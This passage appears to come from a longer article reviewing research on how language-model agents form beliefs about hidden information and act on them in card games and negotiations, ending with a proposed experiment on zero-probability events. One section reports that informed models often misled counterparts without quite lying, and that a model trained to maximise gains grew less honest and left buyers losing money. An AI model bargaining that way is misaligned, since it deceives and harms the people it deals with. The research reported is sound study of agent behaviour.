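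These surprises were also large forecast errors rather than zero-probability actions. The models named the action they thought most likely but didn't give probabilities for the others. Claude underestimated its opponent's action by at least 200 points in 6% of its forecasts, Gemini in 8% and GPT-5.2 in 11%. Before GPT-5.2's late strikes, Claude had written that desperation might overcome its opponent's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, and Gemini had written that repeated false alarms might hide a real attack, but both forecast something milder.

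### Beliefs about hidden cards

In a card game, researchers can calculate what a player should believe and compare it with a model's statements. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 statements about an opponent's hand in two-player poker from Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model. They compared each statement with two calculated beliefs, one based only on the cards and one that also applied Bayes' rule to the opponent's actions.

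The model's beliefs were closer to the first by 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference is small, but it suggests that the model made little use of the opponent's actions. The model also gave weak hands a probability of 17% when the calculation gave 66%. Its changes in belief were three to six times too large and almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (a correlation of about 0.06).

A negotiating agent that updated in this way might change q by about the same amount whether bound rivals were twelve times as likely as free ones to demand 80 or only slightly more likely. People in the box-choosing experiment reacted too little to a surprise, whereas this model's changes were too large and mostly unrelated to the evidence.

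Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, scored more than a million decisions by three small models: Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. The models played five games, including two simplified kinds of poker and Liar's Dice, against four opponents. After each action, the researchers asked the model, in a separate request, for its belief about what the opponent was hiding. They compared its answer with the belief that Bayes' rule would give if the opponent were following an equilibrium strategy.

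The distance between two beliefs here is the share of probability that would have to move to make them equal. On average, the models' beliefs were 0.25 to 0.29 away from the calculated ones. Treating every possibility as equally likely would have been worse, at 0.34 to 0.35. But a player that kept its initial belief whatever the opponent did would have been closer, at 0.17 to 0.23.

With only two types, a distance of 0.27 means q is wrong by 0.27. If the evidence justified a q of 0.5, the agent might report 0.77, accept the demand for 80 and receive 20, even though refusing would have earned it 25 on average.

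The comparison can penalize a correct belief, because it assumes the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy even when it doesn't. One of the four opponents bet whenever it could, so its bets revealed nothing about its cards. A model that detected this and kept its initial belief would have lost marks.

### From belief to action

An accurate belief is useful only if the agent acts on it. Kingston and colleagues checked whether each model's action was a best reply to the belief it had just stated. The models chose a best reply in 39–53% of cases, while picking an action at random would have produced one in 36–38%. Where the models' actions usually varied with what they could see, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo scored 4 points below chance.

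In 10 of 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, the model always chose the same action when given the same options, though the equilibrium strategy varies its choice. The sampling settings were partly responsible. When Kingston and colleagues let the models choose slightly more randomly, the number of combinations with a constant action fell from 16 to 5 out of 46 (this count includes some where the equilibrium strategy is constant too). The results about beliefs hardly changed. The two requests also described the opponent differently, which may explain some of the mismatch between beliefs and actions.

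A model's internal state may also contain better information than its answers. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on repeated two-choice games, a larger version of simplified poker and a word game with a hidden impostor. They trained simple statistical tools called probes to estimate the hidden fact from the numbers inside the model just before it acted. In four of five tasks, these estimates were more accurate than the model's answers.

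The internal estimates gave too much weight to the first and latest observations, and they drifted further from Bayes' rule as play continued. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit this by changing its behaviour partway through a long interaction.

The models also used the information poorly. Choosing the best action for the decoded belief would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. Stating a belief in the prompt had a stronger effect on the models' actions, but it didn't consistently improve their results. So a developer who adds "B is probably bound" to an agent's instructions can't assume the agent will reply correctly.

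### Points that equilibrium play almost never reaches

Kingston and colleagues also came close to testing a zero-probability action. They began some hands with scripted moves that led to parts of the game equilibrium play almost never reaches. The model then took over, and they compared its choices with a reference strategy that included a small chance of every action. A score of 0 means the two matched exactly.

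| Game | Random player | Qwen | OLMo | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.381 | No clear difference from random | 0.321 | 0.516 |
| Leduc poker | 0.452 | No clear difference from random | 0.542 | No clear difference from random |
| Liar's Dice | 0.557 | 0.107 | 0.860 | 0.158 |

Three of the nine results are clearly better than random play and three are clearly worse, but the reference may be unreliable at these points. It came from a version of counterfactual regret minimisation, which does little to refine replies that rarely affect the outcome. In the other two games, the reference gave every action the same probability at all such points, so Kingston and colleagues left those results out. A large distance in the table could therefore mean that a model chose badly or that it chose a reasonable reply that differs from the reference.

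The test also recorded the models' actions without asking them to explain the opponent's unexpected moves. A model could have chosen the reference action because it interpreted those moves correctly, or because it tended to choose that action in every situation. OLMo, for instance, did better than random only in ordinary Kuhn poker, where it always chose the same action when given the same options.

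### Negotiating with a known type

Negotiation tests come closer to the case of the 80–20 demand. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, in which a language model bargains over a price with a simulated counterpart. The counterpart's type consists of its price limit, its urgency and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Fixed formulas determine its offers and acceptances from its type and the history of the talks, so the researchers know exactly what the model is trying to infer.

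One study tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each played 1,800 negotiations and reported its beliefs about the counterpart as it went along. Every frontier model's average error stayed flat or increased over ten rounds, even though seeing more offers should have made its beliefs more accurate. Most of the error came from misjudging the counterpart's stance.

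Models with better beliefs didn't necessarily get better deals either. Grok 4.20 had the smallest error but captured only 60% of the available gains, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. (GPT-4o-mini, a much older model included for comparison, captured 19%.)

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues gave some models the exact probabilities that Bayes' rule assigned to each type in one condition, and the true type in another. The table shows how far each step closed the gap between a model's usual payoff and that of a calculated reference strategy.

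| Model | Exact probabilities | True type instead of probabilities | Gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

A negative figure in the last column means the model did better than the reference, which used a simplified version of the game. GPT-4o-mini played badly even when given the type. The stronger models played well when given the type, but gained little from correct probabilities.

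Learning the type helps partly because it provides facts that no reasoning could have supplied. Even so, the small gain from correct probabilities is discouraging, because in the 80–20 demand A will rarely know whether B is bound and must choose well with a q of, say, 0.55. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) cites a similar finding by Cosentino and others, in which language models built accurate pictures of their counterparts but failed to use them to win concessions.

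In some TERMS-Bench negotiations, the counterpart's messages reflected its stance, and in others they revealed little about it. The wording never changed the counterpart's prices or acceptances, but all 13 models earned less when the messages were informative, by between 1 and 6 percentage points of the available gains. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the models to concede too much and pressure made their play brittle. The loss was smaller when eleven of the models negotiated over real Amazon products, perhaps because a known market price gave them a more reliable guide.

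### Offers and claims under private information

In the main test by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, language models bargained over groceries such as rice and salt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each played both buyer and seller. In each of up to six rounds, both sides made an offer and sent a message. Once the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two offers.

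The researchers varied who knew the other side's limit. Suppose a seller of rice will accept no less than $1.80. An informed buyer knows this, while an uninformed one knows only that the limit lies between $1.20 and $2.10. When only one side knew the other's limit, the informed side did worse with every model, contrary to what standard theory suggests.

| Model | Uninformed buyer's share of the gains | Uninformed seller's share of the gains |
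|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

When both sides knew both limits, each side's share was between 43% and 56%. In about two-thirds of negotiations, uninformed agents opened with an offer the other side could never profitably accept, compared with 5–7% when both sides were fully informed. In the example, an uninformed buyer might start at $1.30. An informed seller knows how much more the buyer could pay and should hold out, but informed models conceded more to uninformed opponents than to informed ones.

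The informed seller already knew the buyer's limit, so a mistaken belief about it can't explain this. The seller may have taken the low offer as a sign of stubbornness, or may have preferred to settle. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the uninformed side's ignorance to a commitment, as in Schelling's account of how weakness can help a bargainer. For an agent facing the 80–20 demand, the results suggest that an extreme offer could win concessions even if it reveals nothing about the rival's type.

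Messages explained only part of the effect. When the researchers removed them from GPT-5.2's negotiations, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, but the uninformed seller's hardly changed.

GPT-5.2 also rated the conversations for honesty and credulity on scales from 0 to 4. Informed agents scored only 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty, because they often misled their counterparts without quite lying. Uninformed agents scored 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity. A second model, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments almost identically but drew the line between misleading and lying in a different place, so the order of the scores is more reliable than their exact values.

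Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own gains, and its honesty scores fell even though deception was not rewarded. In one version, the trained seller's average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading. An agent that believes a rival is bound because the rival says so should ask what the rival's developers rewarded.

These results have limits. In the five-model negotiations, each model faced only a copy of itself, and a profitable deal was always possible. The untrained Qwen3-8B didn't show the advantage for the uninformed side.

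### Ruling out a rival's values

Negotiation research also has an example of how an agent can create its own zero-probability events. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and specially written Bayesian agents in a game of trading coloured chips. Every player valued a green chip at $0.50 and had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each other colour.

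The Bayesian agents assumed that a player accepts any trade that gives it an immediate gain. After each response, they discarded every private value inconsistent with that response. Suppose a player refuses to give up one green chip, worth $0.50, for one red chip. The agents conclude that the player values red at no more than $0.50, but it may value red at $0.80 and be hoping for a better offer. If it later gives up seven green chips for five red ones, the agents conclude that it values red at more than $0.70. No value fits both responses, so the agents have no possible values left to update.

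The Bayesian agents earned more than the people or the language models, but they played only with one another. Each agent followed the rule it assumed the others followed, so the others' moves were unlikely to contradict its beliefs. An agent that might face a patient or careless rival could avoid such contradictions by making unlikely values less probable instead of deleting them.

### Predicting a person's reaction

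An agent that plans to demand 80 from a person might use a language model to predict the reply. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested this use on 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining and other multi-round games. It compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model, trained only to continue text, and an aligned version, trained further to give answers that people approve of.

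Shapira and colleagues found that the base model predicted people's choices better than the aligned version in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Aligned versions did better on one-shot games and on the first round of longer games, where people follow theory more closely. The reply to a demand that breaks an established pattern may depend on resentment, habit or what happened earlier, so aligned models, which companies normally deploy, may predict it less well. They didn't examine unexpected demands separately, so the size of the problem is unknown.

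### A test with a true zero

Kingston and colleagues found that language models sometimes assigned zero probability to cards that the opponent could well have held. Researchers could run the 80–20 demand as an experiment to learn how a model responds when something it gave zero probability happens.

1. Describe the costly-bluff variant, including the 20% prior that B is bound, and show the model the program that B supposedly uses. The program asks for 50 whether B is bound or free, although the rules allow any demand.
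2. Ask for the probability of each demand. Then offer the model 0.01 units for certain if it agrees to lose a million units should B demand 80. A model that states zero and accepts is at least acting as if the chance were below one in 100 million.
3. Announce that B has demanded 80. In separate conversations with identical descriptions of B, ask for q and for a reply.
4. Add that B has confirmed the demand in writing, and ask for q again.

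Two control conditions would show whether the model can apply Bayes' rule. In one, a bound B demands 80 four times in 1,000 and a free B demands it once in 1,000. In the other, both rates are a million times smaller. The correct q is 0.5 in each. If a model gets both right but answers erratically after a move that had probability zero, its problem is with zeros rather than with arithmetic or rare events.

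The researchers couldn't mark q as right or wrong in the main condition. As Milchtaich observes, theorists often choose beliefs at unreached points almost as freely as they choose strategies. But the researchers could alter the game and see how the answer changed.

| How the model reads the demand | Original version, prior 0.2 | Costly bluff, prior 0.2 | Costly bluff, prior 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
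| A slip, equally likely from either type | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A message, interpreted by D1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Proof of a wrong model, replaced with "B is bound" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No information, so both types are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model's answers should also be consistent with each other. If the model knows the confirmation rates used earlier, a q of 0.5 after the demand should become 0.75 after the written confirmation. Its reply should change from refusing to accepting when its stated q passes 0.6. In some runs, the researchers could ask the model before the demand what it would believe if B asked for 80. If it gave a different answer after the demand, that would mean it had no settled belief for that case.

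Sequential equilibrium also provides a way to check whether copies of a model are consistent with each other. Durvasula and Roughgarden explain that when receivers have different private information, their beliefs about an unexpected offer must all come from the same pattern of small errors. Suppose one copy has only the prior of 0.2 and reports a q of 0.5 after the demand. This implies that a bound B is four times as likely as a free B to make the demand by mistake. A second copy has seen a leaked memo that raised its belief to 0.5 before the demand. With the same error rates, it should report 0.8. A report of 0.5 would imply that both types make the mistake equally often, which is inconsistent with the first copy's answer.

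Each trial would need a fresh conversation, because the demand can surprise a model only once.
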